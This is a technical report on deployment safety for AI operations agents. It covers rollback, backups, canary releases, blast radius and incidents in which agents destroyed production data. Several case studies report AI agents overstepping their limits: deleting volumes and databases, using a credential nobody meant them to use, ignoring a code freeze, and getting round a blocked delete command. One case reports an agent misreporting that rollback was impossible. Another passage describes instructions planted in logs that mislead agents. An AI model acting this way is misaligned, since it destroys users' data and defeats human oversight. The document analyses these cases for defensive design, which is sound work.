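3. The database returns an error, because the column no longer exists. The page now fails for every customer, including those who have never owned a gift card.

Adding an empty column would stop the errors, but the phone numbers would be missing. Loading last night's backup would bring back the numbers but delete today's orders. The best repair is to roll forward by recreating the column and filling it from the new table. This works only because the script copied the numbers there before dropping the column.

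The usual way to avoid the problem is to add first and remove later, over several releases:

1. The team adds the new table, which version 1 ignores.
2. Version 2 writes each number to both places but still reads the old column. A script copies the existing numbers across.
3. Version 3 reads the new table and still writes to both.
4. Version 4 uses only the new table.
5. When nobody expects to need version 3 again, the team drops the column.

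Until the team drops the column, it can safely go back one version at any stage. After that, even version 3 would fail, because it still writes to the column. Going back two versions may fail at any stage. If version 2 returns after version 4, for example, it reads a column that nothing has updated since version 4 went live. The wait between steps is therefore part of the protection, and an agent can remove it by releasing versions too quickly. An agent that releases one every 15 minutes can finish all five steps in about an hour. If a fault takes two hours to appear, version 4 is by then the only version that can still run.

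Adding first also protects gradual deployments. Dropping the column while old and new servers run side by side breaks the old ones, even if nobody tries to roll back.

### PocketOS: a deleted volume and the backups nobody could find

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, described the loss of the company's production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the day after it happened. By his account, on 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. That volume held the production database. A single call to Railway's control plane deleted it in nine seconds, with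 no request for confirmation.

Accounts differ about the credential the agent used. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says the agent was "granted" a token with full permissions, which suggests that somebody gave it one for the job. Crane writes that the agent went looking and found the token in an unrelated file. He had created it for adding and removing web domains, and he says he didn't know that it could delete volumes, or that every Railway token had the same power. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine. But Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project, and concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice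 obvious.

The people who gave first-hand accounts agree that the agent used a token nobody had meant it to use and that the token gave access to the whole account, but they disagree about whose fault that was.

Deleting the volume also deleted Railway's backups of it. Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. Rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up to PocketOS in the last three months were missing from its restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. This is a clear case of what Burgess and Couch had warned about, that restoring part of a system can put the whole into a state nobody intended.

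Railway had another set of backups, stored offsite in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Leib reports that on Sunday Crane said Cooper had recovered the data within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem. PocketOS seems to have recovered everything, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still didn't know whether it could.

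When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of its actual reasons, though a wrong guess would fit the facts. Replacing servers from images would not have helped, because the agent never edited a server.

### Replit: the agent said rollback was impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it. SaaStr's account says that after nine days of work the agent deleted a production database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. When its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive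 commands. SaaStr hadn't realised that the development and production versions of its app shared a database.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

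SaaStr accuses the agent of deception, but also notes that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. The agent may not have known that the data could be restored. In either case, an agent that has just deleted a database is an unreliable source on whether the data can be recovered. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost data that he could easily have restored. Replit (2025) announced on 1 August that the agent could now consult the documentation, which should help when it does not know what can be restored.

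Replit also separated its development and production databases. Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. But the agent can still prepare a release that drops a production column, which matters for the phone-number example. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies to production any structural changes that the agent made in development, including deleted columns. Replit warns users about removing columns that the code still needs, and lets them test the change in a temporary copy of production first.

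Undoing such a release takes two separate operations. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include an app's files, the agent's conversation and the contents of its database. But a rollback restores the database only if the user ticks an extra option, and that option covers only the development database. Users restore the production database through another procedure, which doesn't restore the app. Anyone who rolls back the app but forgets the database could end up with version 1 of the app and no phone column in the database.

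### Protecting the data before the agent acts

The simplest lesson from PocketOS is to keep backups under separate credentials. If the backup system has its own account and copies the data out of production, the agent can't delete the copies, even with a token it finds in production. With a nightly backup, the team still loses twelve hours of changes on average. Backups also don't help much with damage that goes unnoticed for a long time. If an agent's script sets one price in a hundred wrongly and nobody notices for a month, a month of backups will contain the wrong prices.

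Someone also has to check that the backups work. In October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026).

A deletion delay keeps data for a while after someone asks to delete it. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through its website, but the older route that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that route and to the backups. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. Delays cost little and would have turned the PocketOS deletion into a brief outage, but somebody has to notice in time. Crane noticed within minutes because his product had stopped working.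 If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at five on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay runs out at five on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't help if the agent logs in to the database and empties the tables, because that doesn't delete the volume.

Write-once storage prevents anyone, even someone with an administrator's password, from changing or deleting a file until a set date. It works well for backups and logs, but not for a live database, which has to change with every order. Write-once storage also preserves mistakes. If an agent accidentally writes customers' card numbers into a log, the team can't remove them until the date passes.

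A database branch lets an agent work on real data without changing the original. Neon, a database company whose technology Replit adopted for its snapshots, creates branches using copy-on-write. A branch starts by sharing the original's stored data, and the system copies only the parts that change, so even a branch of a large database is quick to create. Neon also keeps a history of changes, typically for up to seven days, and can create a branch from any moment in that period.

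Test copies often have empty or invented databases, but a database branch contains production data. On a branch, an agent could drop the phone column, start version 1 and see it fail before touching production. The team would then have to run the tested script on the live database rather than swap in the branch, which lacks the orders customers have placed since it was created. If an agent copies customers' names and addresses from the branch into a public bug report, the disclosure can't be undone, even though the production database is intact.

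### Rewind, repair and replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undo system for an email server, meant to recover the changes that restoring a backup loses. It was designed for human administrators, who roll the server back, fix the mistake and then recover what users have done in the meantime.

During normal operation, a program called a proxy sits between the users and the mail server. It records each request as an intention, such as "delete this message", without relying on what the server did with it. The storage system also takes regular snapshots. When something goes wrong, the administrator works through three steps:

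1. Rewind: restore the server's disks, including the operating system, to a moment before the damage.
2. Repair: fix the cause. The administrator may change anything, and can even install different mail software.
3. Replay: send the recorded requests to the repaired server, in an order that gives consistent results.

Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter on Monday and it discards good mail until Tuesday. Backups from Monday and Tuesday don't contain the discarded messages. But the proxy recorded the messages before they reached the filter, so replay can deliver them.

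The same approach would suit the dropped column. The team could rewind the database to before the release, go back to version 1 and replay the day's orders, keeping both the orders and the phone numbers. This would work only if version 1 could process requests that customers had made through version 2. Brown and Patterson allow sweeping repairs only if the protocol, the format in which users' programs exchange data with the server, stays the same.

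Replay can contradict things that people outside the system have already seen. If a message disappears or changes after somebody has read it, the system compensates by putting a note in her mailbox to apologise and explain. If a sender has already learned that delivery failed, the system doesn't deliver the message during replay, because she may have reacted, perhaps by telephoning instead. To give the administrator time, the system tells the sender at once that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, and typically holds back the final rejection for four hours. A team could likewise hold an operations agent's outgoing messages in a queue for a while. Brown and Patterson have no remedy once a message has gone out, and they say they don't intend to tackle unsending email.

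In tests with 10,000 simulated users, the undo system added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to typical mail sessions and would have produced about 0.45 GB of log per 1,000 users per day. Both seem tolerable. The rewind took almost ten minutes. The storage machine's built-in restore took only eight seconds, but the administrator could not then reverse the rewind. Replay ran at about 1.3 times the speed of the original peak traffic. If a fault went unnoticed for a full day at that load, replay would take more than 18 hours. During that time, users could read their mailboxes but not change them, and new mail would wait.

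The prototype took about 25,000 lines of code. Roughly half was specific to email and took about two person-months. The prototype defined 13 kinds of request, and Brown and Patterson had to specify how to repeat each one and what to do if the result differed. An online shop would need its own definitions for orders, refunds and deliveries. Brown and Patterson measured speed and storage but left the question of whether undo makes human operators safer for later. The prototype kept its log on the same storage machine as the mail, in a separate volume. An agent with full control of that machine could have deleted both, much as one call removed PocketOS's database and backups.

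### Restoring the agent can repeat the action

Many agent frameworks can save a checkpoint of the agent, including its conversation and progress, so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring the checkpoint doesn't restore the outside world. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that even a perfectly restored agent may therefore resume in a situation that never existed, with its own state from one time and the world's from another. Suppose an agent refunds a customer and crashes before it saves another checkpoint. It restarts from the earlier one, concludes that the customer is still owed money, and refunds her again.

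Ordinary programs typically prevent duplicate payments by attaching a unique identifier to each request and reusing it for retries, so that the payment company can recognise the duplicate. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence* that this can fail for an agent, because a language model writes the request from scratch after a restore and may invent a new identifier. The payment company then treats the second payment as a separate one.

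They tested this with simulated services, including a bank. The agent repeated the irreversible action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They used a single model and placed the checkpoint just before the action, so the result shows that a restore can cause repeated actions, but not how often this happens in practice. Their survey also found reports of repeated or stale outside actions in all 12 agent frameworks it covered, including customers charged twice and emails sent again. Wu and colleagues rolled back agents in five systems and found inconsistencies in many runs, though the kinds varied with what each system saved.

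Rollback can also bring back used approvals. If a manager has approved one deletion and the agent has carried it out, restoring an earlier checkpoint can leave the agent with an approval that looks unused. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused it. Any team whose agent needs approval to act should keep such a list where restoring the agent won't change it.

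Frameworks can reduce the risk by saving the result of each outside step and returning that result when the agent resumes. In an example from an AI Engineer conference write-up, a workflow charges a customer, fails to send the receipt, and retries only the receipt when it restarts. But if the charge succeeds and the record of it is lost, the payment company still has to reject the duplicate, which it can do only if both requests have the same identifier. It is probably safest to have ordinary code compute the identifier from something like the invoice number, so that the model never has to generate one. Davineni's fix for configuration files similarly had the model choose the change and ordinary code make the edit.

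Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare each new request with a log of earlier ones, though they haven't built this yet. *Always-On Agents* argues more generally that an agent's outside commitments should remain traceable to whatever authorised them, which requires a log that survives the restore. For example, a Replit rollback returns the agent's conversation to the checkpoint but can't unsend an email that the app has sent since then. Unless the agent can look up what has already been sent, it may well send the email again.

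## Blast radius: how far one agent mistake reaches

Sending a customer the same email twice does little harm, but if an agent makes a mistake in the image that all of a company's servers start from, every customer may notice within minutes. A mistake made through immutable infrastructure can reach further than the same mistake made in place, because an image is meant to give every server the same contents. The fifth premise, that it reaches no further, is therefore false if taken literally. The team can hope that mistakes will also be rarer and shorter, but whether that makes up for the extra reach depends on the size of each effect.

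### One server for an hour, or 200 servers for three minutes

A rough way to compare the two is

expected damage = chance of error × machines affected × minutes to recover

which gives an answer in server-minutes. (One server out of action for one minute is one server-minute.)

Suppose a company has 200 servers. When its agent edits one of them in place, the edit is wrong 2% of the time, and somebody needs an hour to find and fix the mistake. When the agent changes the image instead, the pipeline's tests catch three quarters of the mistakes, so only 0.5% of changes go out with one, and the team can restore the old image in three minutes. These numbers are invented, but they somewhat favor the image approach.

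| How the agent makes the change | Chance of error | Servers affected | Minutes to recover | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits one server in place | 2% | 1 | 60 | 1.2 server-minutes |
| Sends a new image to every server at once | 0.5% | 200 | 3 | 3 server-minutes |
| Tries the new image on 10 servers first, which reveals 90% of the faults | 0.5% | 10 if the trial reveals the fault, otherwise 200 | 3 | 0.44 server-minutes |

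The last figure comes from 0.005 × (0.9 × 10 × 3 + 0.1 × 200 × 3).

Sending the image everywhere is two and a half times as harmful as the in-place edit. The image is a quarter as likely to be wrong and recovery is twenty times faster, which together reduce the harm by a factor of 80, but the image reaches 200 times as many servers. Trying it on ten servers first makes it less harmful than the edit.

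The first row assumes that only one server needs the change, as when a single disk fills up. If all 200 need it, as with a new connection cap, editing them in place does an average of 240 server-minutes of damage. The average is the same whether the agent edits each server separately and gets about four wrong, or runs one command on all 200 that has a 2% chance of being wrong. For a change that every server needs, a new image therefore does much less damage on average, even without a trial. Editing in place does less damage than an untried image only for local repairs, though operations agents probably make a lot of those.

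Averages also don't show how the damage is spread. If one server in 200 is down for an hour, the other 199 can probably handle its load, but losing all 200 for three minutes is an outage. An agent that releases an image every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, would take the whole service down about every other day without a trial and about once every three weeks with one.

The three-minute recovery is the weakest of these assumptions because it holds only when the old image is enough to restore the service. If the mistake damages data and recovery takes a day, sending the image everywhere loses 1,440 server-minutes per change instead of 3. A trial also helps less in that case, since ten faulty servers can write bad data to the database they share with the other 190.

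### What a trial on a few servers catches

Engineers call such a trial a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. In its example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it handles. The overall error rate is 20% if that version handles all the traffic, but 1% if it handles 5% of the traffic.

The calculation above assumed that the trial reveals 90% of faults. It needs to reveal more than about 63% for the image to do less damage than the in-place edit to one server. Published figures for this are hard to find. Google Cloud cites an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents at Waze. Those incidents include some that no release caused, so the catch rate for bad releases is presumably higher. If it were 25%, the staged image would do about 2.3 server-minutes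 of damage, nearly twice as much as the edit.

*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, gives the best account of canaries in practice. It describes how CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, built its own canary system. Well over 75% of the company's outages used to start with a bad deployment. It ran its services in three regions and waited an hour between deploying to each, but many bad releases still reached the third region because nobody had noticed the problem in the first two. Limiting a release to some of the servers doesn't help unless something detects the fault before the release reaches the rest.

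The system they built works as follows:

1. It starts a few servers with the new version and a few more with the old version. Both groups receive real traffic.
2. It compares their errors, delays and memory use. Comparing new servers with other new servers matters because a server that has just started behaves differently from one that has run for a week.
3. If a critical check fails, it rolls back quickly. It watches for longer before it lets a release proceed.

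In the third quarter of 2025, after several months of improvements, the canary system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by only 28%, which suggests that the earlier version missed many bad releases. Dauginis and Chen don't report how many still get through.

CloudKitchens describes two kinds of fault that the comparison missed. If a release accidentally deletes part of a service, the new servers produce no measurements for that part, so there is nothing to compare. Worse, when a release changes the format of shared data, the new servers can show *fewer* errors than the old ones, because only the new ones can read it. An agent that drops the phone number column would cause this pattern, and a simple comparison would support sending version 2 everywhere. CloudKitchens now also follows orders from start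 to finish, which catches faults that aren't visible in any single service.

Agents make canaries harder to run well. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries distort each other's measurements. An agent that releases every 15 minutes can therefore give each canary at most 15 minutes, which is too short to reveal slow faults. Google also notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, but an agent that makes a repair at 3 a.m. tests it on very little traffic.

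### Changes that skip the staged release

A staged release protects against faults in the image. Teams often deploy settings separately from the image, and some of the largest recent outages started with settings changes that involved no AI agent.

Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had released new code region by region. The fault didn't show up during that release because the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. On 12 June somebody added such a policy, with blank fields that the code couldn't handle. Unlike the code, the policy data wasn't released in stages. It reached every region within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere.

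Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in November and December 2025. Configuration changes used to spread across its network within seconds (InfoQ, 2026). By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually and rolls it back automatically if the network's health gets worse. It also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and sends changes to free customers first. In effect, Cloudflare now treats many of its settings the way teams with immutable infrastructure treat images.

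This matters for teams that keep live settings in a central registry, where an agent's one-line edit has both the untested error rate in the table's first row and the reach in its second.

### Agents overreach most on shared controls

For agents, the chance of error appears to rise with the number of machines, although the formula treats the two as independent.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a test release. They wrote each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how exactly it named the target, and whether the action would affect something contained or something shared. The correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task. Ordinary code then checked whether the agent had changed the wrong thing, or more than it needed to.

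Five combinations of agent and model went beyond their authorised scope in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent did something. Agents overstepped in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, but in no more than 38% in any of the other seven categories. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rates in the first two categories to the shared mechanisms behind them. For example, an agent trying to silence one alert may edit a rule that covers many.

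Warnings about the consequences made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described something contained and 64.0% when it described something shared or in production. Naming the exact target helped far more. 68% of actions were correct and stayed within bounds when the instruction named the target fully, compared with 9% when the reference was vaguest.

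Many of the instructions were deliberately vague, nobody could approve or refuse anything, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model with clear instructions should do much better. The comparison between categories is probably more reliable than the rates. It suggests that multiplying an agent's average error rate by its average reach underestimates the expected blast radius, because errors are more common where they reach further.

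### DataTalks.Club: one command and the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, his Claude Code agent deleted the site's entire production infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of homework and projects. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

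Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew this setup well. He wanted to host a second, unrelated website, and he added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course site to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. The events that followed took about an hour.

1. Grigorev was working on a new laptop. Terraform's state file (its record of the real resources) was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the course site as if it didn't exist.
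2. The agent ran Terraform's plan command, which proposed to create about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission checks, so it was already applying the plan by the time he stopped it. Some duplicates now existed beside the real resources.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. It began doing so through AWS's command-line tool.
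4. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder across in an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, and the older state file, which listed the real course site, replaced the current one. He didn't notice.
5. The agent then proposed to finish the job with "terraform destroy", since Terraform had created the duplicates and removing them that way would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

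The deletion removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. AWS deleted the nightly snapshots along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot on its side that he couldn't see. The site was back about 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in its table of answers.

Terraform worked as designed throughout. It planned to create everything when it had no state file, and it destroyed everything listed in the old state file when it had that one. If the agent had run the same command a little earlier, with the state file from that evening, it would have deleted only the duplicates, so the command alone didn't show what would be deleted.

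The declarative tool also affected how much was lost. An agent that deletes resources one at a time has to name the database before deleting it, which gives the agent, or a person watching, a chance to object. The "destroy" command skips that step because the state file supplies the names. Grigorev's file covered both development and production, so one command could reach both. Terraform can list what it is about to delete and wait for confirmation, but his timeline mentions an automatic approval. The same tool helped with the recovery by letting him quickly rebuild the servers and network from the description while he waited for the data.

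Grigorev blames himself, not Claude. He now has the agent write Terraform plans, which he reads and runs himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, put the new site in its own Terraform project, turned on two kinds of deletion lock, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

### Kiro: "delete and recreate the environment"

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system the previous December. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to examine their AWS spending was then unavailable for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's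 approval, which is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

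The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources agree that Kiro's permissions were too broad. The accounts describe different factors in the formula. The agent's choice affects the chance of error, and its permissions affect how far the error reaches. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but would have been less likely to think of it. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) remarks that an engineer probably wouldn't scrap and rebuild something to make a change unless the situation were dire.

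Amazon's shopping site had a run of outages soon afterwards. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) relays reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting on the subject. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". Amazon's explanation describes a blast-radius problem, regardless of whether a person or an agent made the error.

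### Does replacement make deletion look routine?

Advocates of immutable infrastructure have taught people for more than a decade to delete servers freely. Honeycomb terminates one every Tuesday. The usual advice for a malfunctioning Kubernetes container is to delete it and let Kubernetes start another. STRATUS solved most of its ITBench problems by restarting things until the alerts cleared. Language models are trained on a great deal of this advice, so an agent may have learned that "delete and recreate" is a normal repair, and then applied it to an environment or a database that nothing will recreate.

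This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. The wording attributed to Kiro fits it, as does the case of the PocketOS agent that deleted a storage volume to fix a credential problem. But agents also delete things where nobody practises immutable infrastructure. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub. In 134 of them the agent had carried out a destructive operation, including one that deleted 3,421 lines of working code. People report dramatic failures more readily than dull ones, so these counts don't show how often such failures happen. They do suggest that agents may be too prone to delete things in any environment.

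A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give the same agent the same faults in two copies of a system, where the documents describe the servers as disposable in one copy and irreplaceable in the other. They could then count how often the agent deletes a database in each. If the hypothesis is right, it should delete more databases in the copy with "disposable" servers, even though the documents don't call the databases disposable. No one seems to have run this experiment.

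A team can protect itself without knowing the answer. Limiting what a deletion can reach makes more sense than relying on warnings in the instructions, which barely affected the agents that Ji and colleagues tested.

### Ways to shorten the reach

**Separate accounts and state files.** If a company splits its 200 servers evenly among ten Terraform state files, a mistaken "destroy" on one file removes only 20 servers. But the agent could still delete the other 180 through the cloud provider's own tools if its credentials allow that. Putting those servers in a separate cloud account prevents this, as long as the agent has no credentials for that account.

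Grigorev thinks such boundaries are stronger than filters on commands. In the Rootly interview, he retells a story from social media in which somebody blocked an agent from using the standard delete command, so the agent wrote a short Python program to delete the files. He still kept both of his own sites in one AWS account, because two accounts would be too much work for one person. Separation also costs money to maintain, and he made his original mistake while trying to save a few dollars of that cost.

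**Deletion locks.** Grigorev added one in Terraform and one in AWS. Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting makes Terraform reject any plan that would delete the resource. The setting is part of the resource's description, so it disappears if an agent removes the whole description. AWS's lock works at the control plane, which blocks the deletion whichever tool requests it. As Grigorev says, somebody can still switch these locks off on purpose. They stop an agent that deletes the wrong thing by accident, but may not stop one that treats the lock as an obstacle and has permission to remove it.

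**Policy checks on plans.** A program can check Terraform's plan before it is applied and reject it if it breaks a rule. A limit of 20 new resources per change would have stopped the first mistake at DataTalks.Club, and a ban on deleting databases would have stopped the last one. Immutable infrastructure makes such rules harder to write because it regularly deletes servers. If a company replaces all 200 servers every week, a limit on the number of deletions will either block routine work or allow almost anything. The rule has to distinguish servers from whatever holds data. The check also works only if every change passes through it, and Grigorev's agent was running Terraform directly from a laptop.

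**Limits on automatic pruning.** Pruning took down production at Blended Labs, where Flux deleted whatever was no longer in Git. Both Flux and Argo CD let teams exempt chosen resources from pruning, and Argo CD's automatic synchronisation leaves it off by default. Without pruning, anything a team removes from Git keeps running until somebody deletes it by hand, which creates drift. A reasonable compromise is to let the reconciler prune containers freely but require a person to confirm the removal of a database, volume or namespace. A limit on how much one commit can remove would also have helped Blended Labs.

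Amazon chose to add **a second approver** after the Kiro incident. This lowers the chance of a mistake but doesn't limit how much damage one mistake can do. If a reviewer catches half of the bad changes that would otherwise get through, she halves the expected damage. But she has to see the right information. Grigorev was in effect the approver at DataTalks.Club, and he approved a sensible-sounding sentence about cleaning up duplicates. A second person reading the same sentence might well have agreed. A list of the resources to be deleted, including the production database, would have been much harder to approve.

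Too many requests also tire reviewers. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, but someone who approves almost every request gets little practice at spotting a harmful one. One remedy is to ask only about irreversible actions. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a recovery system for services that blocks any irreversible repair unless an operator authorises it through a separate channel, a form of break-glass access.

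The effects of these measures multiply in the formula, which is a good reason to use several. Suppose the company in the example divides its 200 servers among four accounts of 50, and the agent works in one account at a time. A bad image that the trial misses now reaches 50 servers instead of 200. The expected damage falls from 0.44 to 0.005 × (0.9 × 10 × 3 + 0.1 × 50 × 3), or 0.21 server-minutes. If a reviewer also stops half of the bad images, the expected damage falls to about 0.1, less than a tenth of the figure for the in-place edit.

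### When somebody misleads the agent on purpose

Attackers may also cause mistakes deliberately, because an operations agent reads logs, error messages and support tickets, and outsiders can influence what those contain. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes defences for agents on Kubernetes, explains that whatever a tool returns is added to the agent's working text and can affect what it does next. A sentence planted in a log may therefore lead the agent to weaken a server's defences.

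Replacing servers limits how long such tampering lasts, as it does with drift. If a company replaces every server weekly from a clean image, a misled agent's change to one server is gone within seven days, even if nobody notices the attack.

Any account the agent created in the cloud provider's control plane remains after the server is replaced, as does anything it wrote to the database. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns that if an agent carries notes from one session to the next, a single planted instruction can also persist in them. The agent may then tamper with the new server.

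The pipeline also becomes a much better target for attackers. Tampering with the image recipe affects all 200 servers and is reinstalled with each weekly replacement, whereas tampering with one server affects only that server until it is replaced. Al Hasan and Biswas mention a case of this kind in which Amazon narrowly avoided distributing unsafe code in a compromised release of Amazon Q Developer, another of its AI coding tools. A canary may not catch such an attack, because malicious code designed to go unnoticed won't raise the error rate on the first ten servers.

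An agent that proposes changes to an image should not be able to approve them, or to edit the pipeline's tests or the list of people who may approve. Servers can also reject any image that lacks the pipeline's digital signature, which stops an agent from running one it built elsewhere. The signature shows only that the image came through the pipeline, so a reviewer still has to read the image's recipe. If the agent proposes 96 images a day, one reviewer working an eight-hour shift has five minutes for each.

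## Whether the safety comes from immutability or from limiting the agent's actions

An agent that can't approve its own images or edit the pipeline's tests is safer because it can do less, and the same limits would help a company that still edits its servers by hand. Immutable infrastructure tends to bring such limits. Once nobody edits running servers, few people need to log in to them, so teams often remove login access, and most changes then go through review. If a company with immutable infrastructure has fewer accidents with its agent, the cause could be the replaceable servers or the lack of login access.

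The distinction matters because the two changes require very different amounts of work. A company with hundreds of old physical servers could take away an agent's command line in a day, but making every server replaceable would take far longer. A company that has already rebuilt everything from images may also wrongly conclude that its agent is now safe with an administrator's credentials.

### Four environments and four mistakes

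Suppose four companies each run the same agent on an identical setup of ten web servers and one database. Two apply changes directly to running servers (mutable). In the other two, each change becomes a new version that a pipeline tests and rolls out (immutable). Within each pair, one company gives the agent broad permissions and the other narrow ones.

The broad agent can change anything. In the immutable company, it can edit any description, including the Terraform files, and accept its own edits. The narrow agent can only restart one web server at a time, take one out of traffic, or set the connection cap to between 500 and 3,000.

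The agent then makes the same four mistakes everywhere.

| Mistake | Mutable, broad | Mutable, narrow | Immutable, broad | Immutable, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an unrelated setting and forgets it | Stays until somebody finds it | Blocked | Recorded and easy to revert | Blocked |
| Raises the cap to 2,000 and overloads the database | Outage | Outage | Outage, unless a staged release catches it; the old image ends it | Same as immutable, broad |
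| Restarts all ten servers at once | Short outage | Blocked | Short outage | Blocked |
| Deletes the database | Loses everything since the last backup | Blocked | Loses everything since the last backup | Blocked |

Narrow permissions block three of the four mistakes, whether the servers are mutable or immutable. They don't block the second, because raising the cap is sometimes the right repair. Immutability makes the first two mistakes easier to find and undo, but does nothing about the last one, which is the worst. The company with mutable servers and broad permissions should therefore suffer most, and the one with immutable servers and narrow permissions least. The company with mutable servers and narrow permissions should do better than the one with immutable servers and broad permissions.

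This prediction depends on which mistakes are considered and over what period. The agent's permissions matter most over an afternoon. But after five years, a company with mutable servers and a narrowly restricted agent still has servers full of old edits by its own staff, and when one fails, nobody may be able to rebuild it.

### Narrow permissions without immutable servers

Kubernetes already lets a team restrict an agent without changing how the team deploys software. Its ordinary permissions specify which kinds of action an account may take on which kinds of object. They can stop an agent from changing the number of copies of a service, but they can't forbid only a change to zero while allowing other changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* addresses this limitation with an admission rule, which inspects the contents of each request before Kubernetes accepts it. The example rule applies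 only to agents' accounts and rejects requests to delete a service, scale one to zero, or change anything in the namespaces that belong to Kubernetes or the agents. The Kubernetes API server enforces the rule, so it applies even if an agent bypasses its usual tools and calls the API directly with a stolen credential.

Such rules are hard to write well. This one covers only two kinds of object, the ones that run services, so something else has to stop the agent from deleting a storage volume. The rule would also let the agent cut a service from 100 copies to one. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much harm the rule would prevent.

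### Seven actions and a program that checks them

*Rebooting Microreboot* (April 2026), by Laurent Bindschaedler of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, does measure harm. Its title refers to the microreboot, an older technique of restarting only the part of a program that has failed. This is riskier in a system made of many services that call one another. Bindschaedler used records of calls between services at Alibaba to count how many services a single restart affects. The median was 8, the 99th percentile was 59 and the maximum was 177. One service had 74 others calling it.

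His system keeps the language models away from the controls:

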